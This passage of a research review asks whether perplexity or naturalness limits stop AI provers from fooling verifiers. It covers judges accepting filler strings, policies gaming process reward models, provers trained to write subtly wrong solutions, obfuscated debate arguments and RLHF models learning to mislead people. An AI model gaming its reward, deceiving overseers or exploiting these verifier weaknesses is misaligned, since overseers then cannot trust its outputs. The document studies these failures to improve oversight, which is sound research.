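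Li and colleagues also used their strings to *harden* judges, training them to reject such text. Each judge saw 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half a mixture of bare strings, wrong answers, and strings inside plausible sentences. The team trained each judge on strings from its own family of models and tested it on strings from other families. For Qwen3-30B, the false acceptance rate fell from 98.3% to 0.4%. It was 10.3% on 3,954 strings from a new search, so the 0.4% rate was partly due to luck in the choice of test strings.

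Omni-Judge was harder to fix. Training on randomly picked strings made it slightly worse, raising the rate from 30.4% to 32.3%. The team then sorted the strings into nine types and trained the judge on equal numbers of each, which lowered the rate to 10.0%. A judge apparently learns to reject the types of text it has seen rather than odd text in general.

The hardened Qwen3-30B was also more robust in training. None of its 20 runs collapsed, and on the first set of problems the average number of false acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42. Empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74 over all the runs, although the training examples were about short strings, not empty answers.

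### How much a limit would remove

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a test by Li and colleagues, who removed every string that contained a special symbol or chat marker, or that mentioned an answer, a solution or a verdict. They then measured how often each judge accepted one of the remaining strings in place of an answer. The false acceptance rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4% for Omni-Judge and from 98.3% to 94.5% for Qwen3-30B. On this measure, a limit that excludes odd symbols would remove about 95% of Omni-Judge's known failures and 4% of Qwen3-30B's.

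The figure for Omni-Judge probably overstates how much a naturalness limit would help, because the test also removed strings made of ordinary words. After the first, unsuccessful attempt to harden this judge, 99% of its failures on one collection of problems came from strings built around the plain English phrase "Reference Answer". These strings work by imitating the layout of the judge's own instructions, and a perplexity limit might well let them through. The figure for Qwen3-30B is more reliable, and a separate check supports it. When the team stripped the markers and tidied the spacing in every string, the judge's false acceptance rate went from 96% to 97%.

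The share of failures that a naturalness limit removes therefore depends on where the verifier is weak. Omni-Judge is weak mainly against text that looks like part of its own input format, and much of that text is strange enough to exclude. Qwen3-30B will accept a friendly "Okay," which no reasonable definition of natural language excludes. One can't tell which case applies from a verifier's accuracy or size, so someone has to find its failures first and then check how many the limit removes. No one has yet sorted the failures this way for the more realistic setting, where the string follows a wrong answer.

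The answer also depends on what "natural" means. In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found universal phrases, which are short texts that raise a judge's score for whatever they are added to. Zhang and colleagues call these phrases readable, while Li and colleagues say they would not arise from a policy's natural output. Both descriptions can be true, since a phrase can consist of real words in an order no one would use. The phrases would therefore stay in the threat set under a limit based on readability, but not under one based on what a policy emits.

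A naturalness or perplexity limit would still allow some of the arguments that fooled the judge after hardening. Li and colleagues give an example in which the prover had to find the sine of 600 degrees. It correctly subtracted 360 to get 240, but then placed 240 degrees in the fourth quadrant instead of the third. The judge accepted the argument, which was coherent mathematics apart from that mistake.

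## Do verifiers mistake fluency for valid reasoning?

A judge that accepts a wrong value for the sine of 600 degrees may be unable to do the trigonometry, or it may be swayed by an argument that reads like good mathematics. The difference matters for a naturalness limit because a verifier that favours fluent text probably rejects most strange text already, so adding a perplexity filter stops little that would have got through. The filter and the verifier then both tend to let through fluent arguments that are wrong.

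An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of all wrong arguments are fluent and half are strange, and that a filter stops exactly the strange ones. Without the filter, three verifiers each accept 20% of wrong arguments, but they differ in which ones they accept.

| Where the verifier errs | Fluent wrong arguments it accepts | Strange wrong arguments it accepts | Wrong arguments that get through, no filter | Wrong arguments that get through, with filter |
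|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally on both | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Mostly on fluent text | 38% | 2% | 20% | 19% |
| Mostly on strange text | 2% | 38% | 20% | 1% |

The same filter halves one verifier's errors, barely reduces another's and nearly eliminates the third's. A deceptive prover that knows about the filter would write only fluent text, and would then succeed against these verifiers 20%, 38% and 2% of the time, respectively.

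### Style and logic in process reward models

A *process reward model* scores each step of a piece of reasoning. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three: the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork models estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the team used the last step's score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score instead.

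They first had GPT-4o edit worked solutions and the questions that went with them. Four kinds of edit changed only the wording or its order, and the other four damaged the reasoning or its connection to the question. For example, an edit might change the question to put Jeff's workplace 8 miles away while the solution still used 3 miles, or add a baseless assumption to the solution that two numbers are both greater than 20. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two larger models.

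| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made more concise | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models, Skywork and Qwen, correctly ignored changes of style. Tiwari and colleagues report that they failed in opposite ways when the logic was damaged. When a solution was paired with an unrelated question, Skywork usually lowered its score by about 0.8, while Qwen mostly left it unchanged. With false assumptions, Qwen often cut the score to nearly zero but missed many cases, and Skywork's scores changed little.

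The averages support only the second half of this claim. Qwen's score fell much further than Skywork's when the team added a false assumption, but it also fell further when they swapped the question. An average drop of 0.20 for Skywork is hard to reconcile with a typical drop of 0.8. The safer conclusion is that both models missed many errors and that Skywork was especially poor at detecting false assumptions.

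The paper calls these models "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". The editing test is weak evidence for that because every version of a solution was fluent, and nobody checked whether a correct but clumsy solution would score worse than a smooth one. The false assumption also reads well, so a pure fluency detector would not have penalized it, but it lowered a solution's score by 0.78 points on average with Qwen.

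### Training against the reward models

The results were much worse when the team used the reward models for training. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult US school mathematics competition, with the reward model's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With Qwen, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but this seems to merge the two runs, since the paper describes only the Qwen run as passing 0.9.

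The two runs also failed differently. Under Skywork, the model learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Under Qwen, it answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no wrong step, so a reward model that penalizes wrong steps has nothing to penalize. Near-empty answers had also fooled other judges, but this one is a complete, ordinary sentence.

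The choice of problems made a bad result more likely. The small model could solve almost none of them, so nearly all the solutions that training could reinforce were wrong. A more capable model might have learned some mathematics from the same rewards. Still, a sound verifier would have kept giving the wrong solutions low scores.

To find out what the Skywork-trained model had learned, the team tested it on problems from the 2025 competition and then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, they should survive rephrasing. The original model's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained model's 0.641, and the rephrased versions 0.472. Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style the part of the gain that rephrasing removed:

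$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

They attribute the remaining 57% to content, but most of it can't be better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems hardly changed. Rephrasing preserves more than the logic, including the number of steps and the kinds of claim a solution makes, and the model may have learned to exploit those. The calculation also assumes that rephrasing would not have lowered the original model's scores. This is plausible because rephrasing had a tiny effect in the editing test, but that test used the larger Skywork model and ordinary solutions.

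The 43% also does not measure fluency. GPT-4o's rephrased solutions were presumably at least as fluent as the small model's, but they scored lower. The trained model seems to have learned particular phrasings that Skywork scores highly. The study does not report perplexities, so it is unclear whether a perplexity filter could have caught them.

### Do model judges prefer predictable text?

Studies of model judges did measure perplexity, and the early ones found a clear bias towards low-perplexity text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two chat models. The researchers asked language models to judge the same pairs and computed each answer's perplexity under the judging model. Most judges tended to favour the answer with lower perplexity, and several, including models from the Llama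 2 and Llama 3 series, did so more strongly than people. For most judges, it made little difference whether they had written one of the answers themselves. Wataoka and colleagues therefore suggested that *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, is a preference for familiar text. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models they measured.

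*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) compared GPT-4 with human experts as graders of news summaries. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, and those it scored 2 averaged 8.15. Summaries that the experts scored 5 and 2 averaged 6.36 and 6.80, so GPT-4's scores tracked perplexity much more closely. GPT-4's scores also tracked the perplexity of the original news articles, which was unrelated to the experts' scores.

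Both results are correlations. Neither team changed an answer's perplexity while keeping its quality the same, and the tasks were chat and summarization, where fluency is part of quality. Attempts in 2026 to separate familiarity from other explanations have had mixed results.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's answers. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from other judges. A judge's average perplexity was about 2 on answers from its own family and about 4 on other answers. Adding this difference in predictability to the statistical model shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability caused that part of the effect.

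*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) matches texts on perplexity more directly. Judges decided whether an output met specific criteria, such as passing a given test of computer code. The paper measures bias by dividing how often a judge wrongly passes its own failed outputs by how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for simple instructions such as "no commas". So on code, judges favoured their own work even over other text of broadly similar predictability. The match is coarse, since a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable within that quarter. The ratios for less predictable text are too uncertain to use, because few of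 a judge's own outputs fall there.

Other results also suggest that fluency is not the whole explanation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges scored the same text differently when told who wrote it, which perplexity cannot explain. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges compared answers in different languages, and their preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to roughly 9–16% of the variation. When the difference in perplexity was the same, judges still favoured English.

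Earlier studies may have greatly overstated how much judges prefer their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases where a judge had given a wrong or inferior answer and then chose between that answer and a better one. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and asked again. On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older method would have measured. On a set of competition maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers a 28.3% chance of being the better one, and gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own by 20 points.

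Roytburg and colleagues think that judges are often just unsure about problems they could not solve. If an unsure judge guesses at random, its errors are unrelated to fluency, and a filter would remove a proportionate share of them. But the experiment controlled for who wrote an answer and not for how fluent it was, so an unsure judge could still rely on fluency.

There is also little sign that training a raw language model into an assistant gives it a preference for predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through that training. The models' own short stories became more predictable, by 7–9% per token in one family and about 24–25% in the other. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, training increased their preference for the more predictable one by less than one percentage point.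 The study used only ten story prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Judging stories also differs from checking proofs, so this is only indirect evidence about verifiers.

### Persuasive phrases and plausible explanations

These studies mostly leave open whether fluent wording can get a *wrong* solution accepted. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested one version of this question by adding persuasive phrases to flawed maths solutions. GPT-4o wrote the solutions with deliberate errors, people checked them, and 14 model judges marked them from 0 to 5. The phrases used seven techniques, including flattery, appeals to pity, claims that an expert had approved the solution, and "consistency", which meant telling the judge that it had supported such reasoning before.

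Consistency worked best, but the effects were small. On the problem sets where it raised the average mark, the average increase was 3.55%, or roughly 0.1 points out of 5. Pity was the weakest, at 0.89%. These averages overstate the typical effect because they leave out the cases where a phrase made no difference or lowered marks. Among the four judges reported in detail, the largest increase from one technique was 8.0%, when GPT-3.5's average on one competition set rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two techniques raised marks by up to 10.6% with another judge, Qwen 2.5 14B.

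Persuasive text lowered GPT-4o's average mark in 28 of 42 combinations of seven techniques and six problem sets. Telling it that most people agreed with the solution lowered the mark on every set, by 2.6% to 6.5%. Only the technique that stressed the writer's effort raised its marks fairly reliably, on five of the six sets and by at most 4.2%.

More worryingly, the four judges gave these flawed solutions average marks between 2.58 and 4.40 out of 5 even without any persuasion. Some of that may be fair partial credit for a good derivation with one slip. But if such marks were used to accept or reject solutions, with a pass mark of 3, many of the wrong ones would pass without a persuasive phrase.

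*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of fluent wording from that of apparent reasons. It tested 14 judges that handle both images and text on wrong answers with and without explanations. Adding a plain, plausible explanation lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points. A deliberately persuasive explanation had no greater effect, lowering it by 12.5 points.

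The study also used empty explanations, which had the same format but gave no support for the answer. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation, the judge accepted 10% with an empty explanation and 36–39% with a plausible one. If the empty explanations were about as fluent as the plausible ones, most of this effect came from the explanations' content rather than their fluency, which means the judges were weighing reasons but accepting bad ones. A perplexity filter would be of little use here, because a plausible reason doesn't have to look strange.

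### When a filter adds protection

For a given collection of wrong arguments, the filter and the verifier give independent protection if the verifier is equally likely to accept those above and below the perplexity threshold T:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong},\ \mathrm{PPL} \le T) = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong},\ \mathrm{PPL} > T).$$

The share of wrong arguments that get past both the filter and the verifier is then the share that passes the filter multiplied by the share the verifier accepts, as in the first row of the invented example. The filter helps less than this if the left side is larger, and more if the right side is. None of the studies in this section reports both rates, so we can only guess where a particular verifier belongs.

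In their third test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, then tried the strings on eight solutions that the search had not used. On the small Skywork model, a 100-token string raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924. The best result on the larger Skywork model was a much smaller rise, from 0.320 to 0.389. On Qwen, the 100-token string lowered the average from 0.287 to 0.245.

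The strings that worked on the small Skywork model contained many connecting words, such as "Therefore" and "Thus", along with formatting tokens. The words are common, but a run of them is not ordinary mathematical writing, and the paper does not count these strings as natural text. A windowed filter would therefore probably have stopped many of them. It would have been much less effective against the elaborate wrong solutions that the same reward model encouraged in training, if those were as readable as they sound.

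Qwen looks like the verifier in the second row of the example. It resisted the optimised strings, so a filter against strange text had little to add, but it gave full marks to a plain English sentence that solved nothing. Its resistance is also less certain than it looks, because the search for strings may just have been poor. The search was meant to raise Qwen's average score, but on the solutions used for the search, the score fell from 0.658 with no string to 0.437 with the best 100-token string. A better search might find strings that work.

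Judges can also prefer disfluent text. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which of two texts was "more creative", one of their partly trained judges preferred stories with their words scrambled to the originals 87% of the time. Scrambled stories have high perplexity, so even a crude perplexity filter would have removed most of these errors. The same judge passed the test when asked which text was "better", so the wording of the instructions can determine whether a filter is useful.

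A filter can still be useful when a verifier generally scores fluent text higher. The verifier can give random nonsense low scores but optimised nonsense high ones, as the reward model in the gibberish attack did. A filter can protect against such optimised strings even when it hardly changes the error rate on ordinary wrong answers.

The choice of reference model also matters, because Awuni and colleagues found that judges predict text from their own model family better and favour it. If the reference model, verifier and prover all come from one family, the prover's text will tend to pass the filter easily and the verifier will tend to judge it more favourably. A reference model from another family, or a table of word-pair counts, avoids this overlap.

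## Can a natural-looking argument still carry a deception?

Suppose that a correct solution has 200 tokens with an average surprisal of 1 nat, which makes its perplexity e, or 2.72. A deceptive prover changes one number, and the new token costs 5 nats more than the right one did. The total rises from 200 to 205 nats, so the perplexity becomes

$$e^{205/200} = e^{1.025} \approx 2.79.$$

Honest solutions differ from one another by more than that. If single-token surprisal has a standard deviation of 2 nats and tokens vary independently, the average over 200 tokens has a standard deviation of 2/√200, or about 0.14 nats. Perplexities between 2.4 and 3.1 would then be ordinary, and a cap of 3.1 would allow five such errors.

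The later steps don't reveal the error either. Once the paint solution has the wrong quotient, a reference model should assign high probability to the wrong totals that follow from it, and lower probability to a sudden return to the correct answer.

Windowed perplexity is only slightly better at exposing the mistake. In a window of 10 tokens, the wrong number raises the perplexity from 2.7 to 4.5, no more than an unusual name might. If the reference model is nearly certain of the right number, the wrong one might add 15 nats instead of 5. The window's perplexity would then be about 12, which a strict filter could catch, though the whole text's would still be only 2.93. The prover can avoid this by putting its mistake where the right continuation is hard to predict. In one high-scoring wrong solution that Kirchner and colleagues print, the arithmetic is correct, but an equation misrepresents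 the problem's wording.

### True statements and familiar mistakes

A deceptive argument need not contain any false statement. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments with *debate*, in which two parties argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. People played all the roles, and many of the questions were about physics. Under the early rules, the honest debater had to pick one of the opponent's claims to challenge. Dishonest debaters could therefore make claims that were each correct but together suggested the wrong answer, leaving the honest debater no false claim to challenge. The team changed the rules so that a debater could also challenge whether the claims supported the answer. A verifier that reads a single argument has no opposing debater to raise that challenge.

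A prover can mislead through its choice of what to report, even when the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a protocol in which a prover reports a probability for each step of a long computation. If the opponent disputes a report, the verifier makes its own estimate and rejects the report if the two differ by at least 1/(4d), where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the result. For K = 1 the tolerance is 1/600. A prover can shift every report by less than the tolerance, in a direction that depends on some unrelated matter, and so pass on information about that matter without losing the debate. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

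This is a mathematical result about information, not a measurement of what people come to believe. It also falls outside soundness as defined for verifiers, because the prover's main claim can be true. On beliefs, Holland and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, in which language models used evidence to manipulate beliefs without making directly false claims.

Common misconceptions sound natural because they are familiar. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions designed to elicit such errors from models, calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely given a model's training text. An example would be the belief that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. When people repeat a mistake more often than they correct it, a perplexity limit favours the mistake. A larger reference model may not help, since it also learns to predict what people write, and *TruthfulQA*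 warns that scale alone does not solve the problem.

### Flaws that nobody can find

The physics debates also revealed a worse problem, which Barnes and Christiano call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which both sides knew there was a mistake but neither knew where.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A test can prove that the number is a product of smaller primes without finding them, and finding them was far from feasible at the time. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. If the honest debater could always tell which one, they could repeat the question for other values of X, narrow the range, and find a factor. So the honest debater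 can only reply that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might find this particular argument suspicious. In their physics questions, the dishonest arguments looked much more like honest ones. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater finds a subclaim that would support the wrong answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues from that subclaim and repeats the process. If ten such subclaims were independent, the chance that all ten were true would be 1 in 1,024, so the debater would almost certainly have some false premises to build on, without knowing which they were.

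Checking steps at random helps little. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2% chance of finding it. A naturalness limit is no more useful, since the recipe already requires every claim to sound honest. Token-level surprise is unlikely to help either, because a reference model with no more knowledge of physics than the debaters has no basis for assigning the bad step a lower probability than the good ones. It might assign the final answer a low probability, but that would not locate the flaw.

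The evidence for this problem consists of worked examples by a small group of capable people, so it doesn't show how often such arguments succeed. Barnes and Christiano concluded that one can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. Writing everything out for inspection may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of a computation a human could judge can be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own computation is short.

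Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address the problem by changing the opponent's task. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The estimator never has to find the flaw. It can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is wrong.

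Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation. For an honest prover to be sure of winning, its argument must be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion much. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

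This theorem places no condition on wording, so it covers deceptive arguments that a naturalness limit would let through. However, it applies to idealised players in a debate, not to a learned verifier reading a finished text. The protocol also rejects correct arguments when the prover can find only unstable ways to break them down.

### Training a model to deceive

People designed the obfuscated arguments by hand, but Kirchner and colleagues used training to find the deceptions. They added 100,000 machine-written problems to a collection of grade-school maths problems, then gave half to the prover and half to the verifier.

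Each round began by training a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. A fresh copy of the prover then trained by reinforcement learning, taking the honest or the deceptive role at random. It received more reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, provided they were correct in the honest role and wrong in the deceptive role. The round ended when the deceptive role's wrong solutions scored as high as the honest role's correct ones. In the main runs, the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute.

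The small penalty for drifting from the starting model was not enough to keep the writing natural. For comparison, the team trained a prover with the same penalty but rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways, and became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

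The provers in the main runs stayed readable, apparently because the verifier rewarded readable solutions. A verifier one tenth as large did not have this effect. The prover trained with this smaller verifier was asked for the age of a girl's father. It wrote line after line about defining "some useful concepts" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

Most of the deceptive solutions improved differently, by having fewer and less obvious flaws. One from the first round adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. One from early in the next round discusses what the word "lemonade" suggests. The paint solution, with its single wrong quotient, came two rounds after that. When the team had GPT-4 rate small portions of the solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating within a solution stayed very low.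 So a typical solution still had a flaw that GPT-4 could detect, but the text around it was sounder.

The verifier also gave a high score to a late solution with obvious errors, from the same round as the paint solution. It assigns 11 days to November, calculates 28 − 11 as 14, and concludes that a man needs to cut down 17 trees for firewood, when the right answer is 8.

The team also trained a very small classifier to tell which role had written a solution. It was almost always right at the end of the first round, but hardly better than guessing in the last. By then, a limit based on obvious differences from honest writing would have excluded almost nothing. The training probably removed these differences, because any distinctive style in one round's deceptive solutions gives the next verifier an easy way to reject them.

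A stronger classifier might still have found differences, including the mistakes themselves. The result also depended on the reward. With another reward, which put being wrong ahead of being convincing, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart, and the verifier did not consistently become harder to fool. Training was also not the only reason the flaws were subtle, because the prompt for the deceptive role asked for a subtle flaw in an otherwise coherent explanation. But the prompt was the same in the early rounds, when the flaws were crude.

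The evidence that people also found the later flaws harder to spot is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people had one minute per solution. Their accuracy on deceptive solutions was fairly high but fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they showed the rounds in order over about a month, so practice may have hidden part of the decline, or fatigue may have exaggerated it. The main study randomised the order and collected almost 16,000 judgments from 75 people, but it did not include the deceptive prover's solutions.

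### Deception without instructions to deceive

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), without telling them to deceive anyone. In RLHF, a reward model learns to imitate human ratings, and a language model then trains to score highly on it. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote programs and was rewarded for passing two easy tests, a stand-in for how people check code.

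For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
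| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In the reading task, the models made up evidence even before training, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing, and the arguments were more consistent, quoted the passage selectively, and contained subtler errors about cause and effect. All of these changes make a wrong argument look more like an honest one.

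The code changed in the opposite direction. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on their own simple tests, which these programs often passed. A readability limit might therefore have excluded some of the programs but few of the arguments.

Whether ordinary training would produce these effects is in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer. This left the language model little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models never received the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

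Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward rise while accuracy fell. That pattern did not return when they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They did not repeat the human study or retrain with the other two rewards. They also found a milder form of the same fault in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off. Wen and colleagues told them that limiting the information was deliberate.

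The criticism undermines the claim that standard feedback training teaches models to mislead people. It is less of a problem for the claim that people accept coherent false arguments, since the people in the study saw the passages and accepted more wrong answers. The faults in the training also resemble a situation that can arise in practice, where a verifier lacks the sources behind an argument and can judge only how plausible it sounds. A prover trained against that verifier learns to sound plausible.

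### When false claims are less likely

*Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) proposed that false claims have higher perplexity than true ones if a language model first reads relevant evidence, because true claims share more words with that evidence.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, found that perplexity differs between claims even when the model is given no evidence. GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of 96.74 to "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" and 201.10 to the same sentence with "helps" in place of "prevents". Over seven or eight tokens, this is a total difference of 5 to 6 nats, about the same as for the wrong number in the 200-token solution. A difference of that size doubles the perplexity of the short claim but raises that of the long solution by less than 3%.

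Lee and colleagues then gave GPT-2 the evidence and used 50 labelled examples to choose a threshold. The method correctly classified 74.7% of scientific claims about Covid-19 and 67.5% of claims based on Wikipedia, compared with 58.7% and 50% for always giving the more common answer. On Covid-19 claims that journalists had checked, many of them about politics and society, it got 73.6% right, below the 77.4% from always answering "unsupported".

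Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, tested likelihood on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. They measured the chance that a random true statement scores better than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Perplexity achieved 0.72 in English, 0.56 in Hindi and 0.64 on average. They also tried comparing how likely a model finds the same statement y after text that introduces a true statement and after text that introduces a false one:

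$$\hat{E}(y) = \log q(y \mid \text{true}) - \log q(y \mid \text{false}).$$

Rare words and awkward phrasing make y less likely in both cases, which cancels much of their effect. This score, averaged over the tokens, reached 0.78 in English and 0.69 across the eight languages.

A language model can also assign higher probability to false statements than to true ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) includes negated statements such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", which is true but an odd thing to write. "Nariz" means "nose", so the false statement that it does not mean "nose" at least pairs two related words. Truth and log-probability under the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a correlation of −0.89 on such statements about Spanish words and −0.63 on negated statements about cities. A perplexity limit would tend to remove the true statements first.

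These results make sense if likelihood mainly tracks what is typical. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) compares model probabilities with human ratings of how common events are, such as an actor winning an award. An event can be typical without having happened, so a deceptive prover can falsely claim that such an event occurred.

One falsehood may also make the next more predictable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event happened. They marked about 2.1% of mentions as events that certainly had not happened. Two mentions from the same article were both of this kind about twice as often as they would be if such mentions were spread at random. A language model could therefore learn to predict more falsehoods after the first. This evidence is indirect,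 because an honest article can also mention an event that did not happen.

In a long argument, the biggest obstacle is that the other tokens dilute a false claim's effect on perplexity. If the standard deviation is again 2 nats per token and a false claim has 5 nats more total surprisal than a true one, perplexity would rank a true 8-token claim ahead of a false one 73% of the time. This is close to Srey and colleagues' English result, though partly by luck, because the 2 nats is a guess. For two 200-token solutions, one correct and one with a single false claim, the figure falls to 55%.

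Scoring each claim separately avoids the dilution but raises false alarms. Suppose the 200-token solution contains 25 claims, one of them false. On the same assumptions, a threshold that catches the false claim half the time would also flag four or five of the 24 true ones. With a score as good as the 0.78 that Srey and colleagues achieved in English, such a threshold would still flag about three.

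## What does closeness to an honest writer guarantee mathematically?

A perplexity cap applies to one text at a time, so a prover can write a text that passes the cap as often as it likes. One can instead limit how often the prover writes each text, compared with an honest writer answering the same questions. In the 200-token solution, the wrong number had 5 nats more surprisal than the right one, which makes it e⁵, or about 148, times less likely in honest writing. If a prover always writes the wrong number but otherwise writes like the honest writer, it produces the wrong version roughly 148 times as often as the honest writer does, even though the solution's perplexity is ordinary.

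A *density-ratio limit* caps that factor. Write h(z | x) for the probability that the honest writer answers question x with text z, and p(z | x) for the prover's probability of doing so. The limit requires

$$p(z \mid x) \le C\, h(z \mid x) \quad \text{for every text } z.$$

Let B be the set of fooling texts, meaning wrong arguments that the verifier accepts. Adding up the inequality over all the texts in B gives

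$$p(B \mid x) = \sum_{z \in B} p(z \mid x) \le C \sum_{z \in B} h(z \mid x) = C\, h(B \mid x).$$

So the prover's chance of writing a text that fools the verifier is at most C times the honest writer's chance of writing one by accident. If the honest writer does this once in 10,000 solutions and C is 100, the prover fools the verifier at most 1% of the time.

The derivation uses only the overall frequency of fooling texts in honest writing, so it covers gibberish and subtle errors alike, and nobody has to know which texts fool the verifier. People can estimate this frequency from samples. If 30,000 honest solutions contain no fooling text, the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. However, making this estimate still requires someone to find out which of the accepted solutions are wrong. An average over questions is also not enough if the prover can choose the question, because the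 honest writer may produce fooling texts far more often on some questions than on others.

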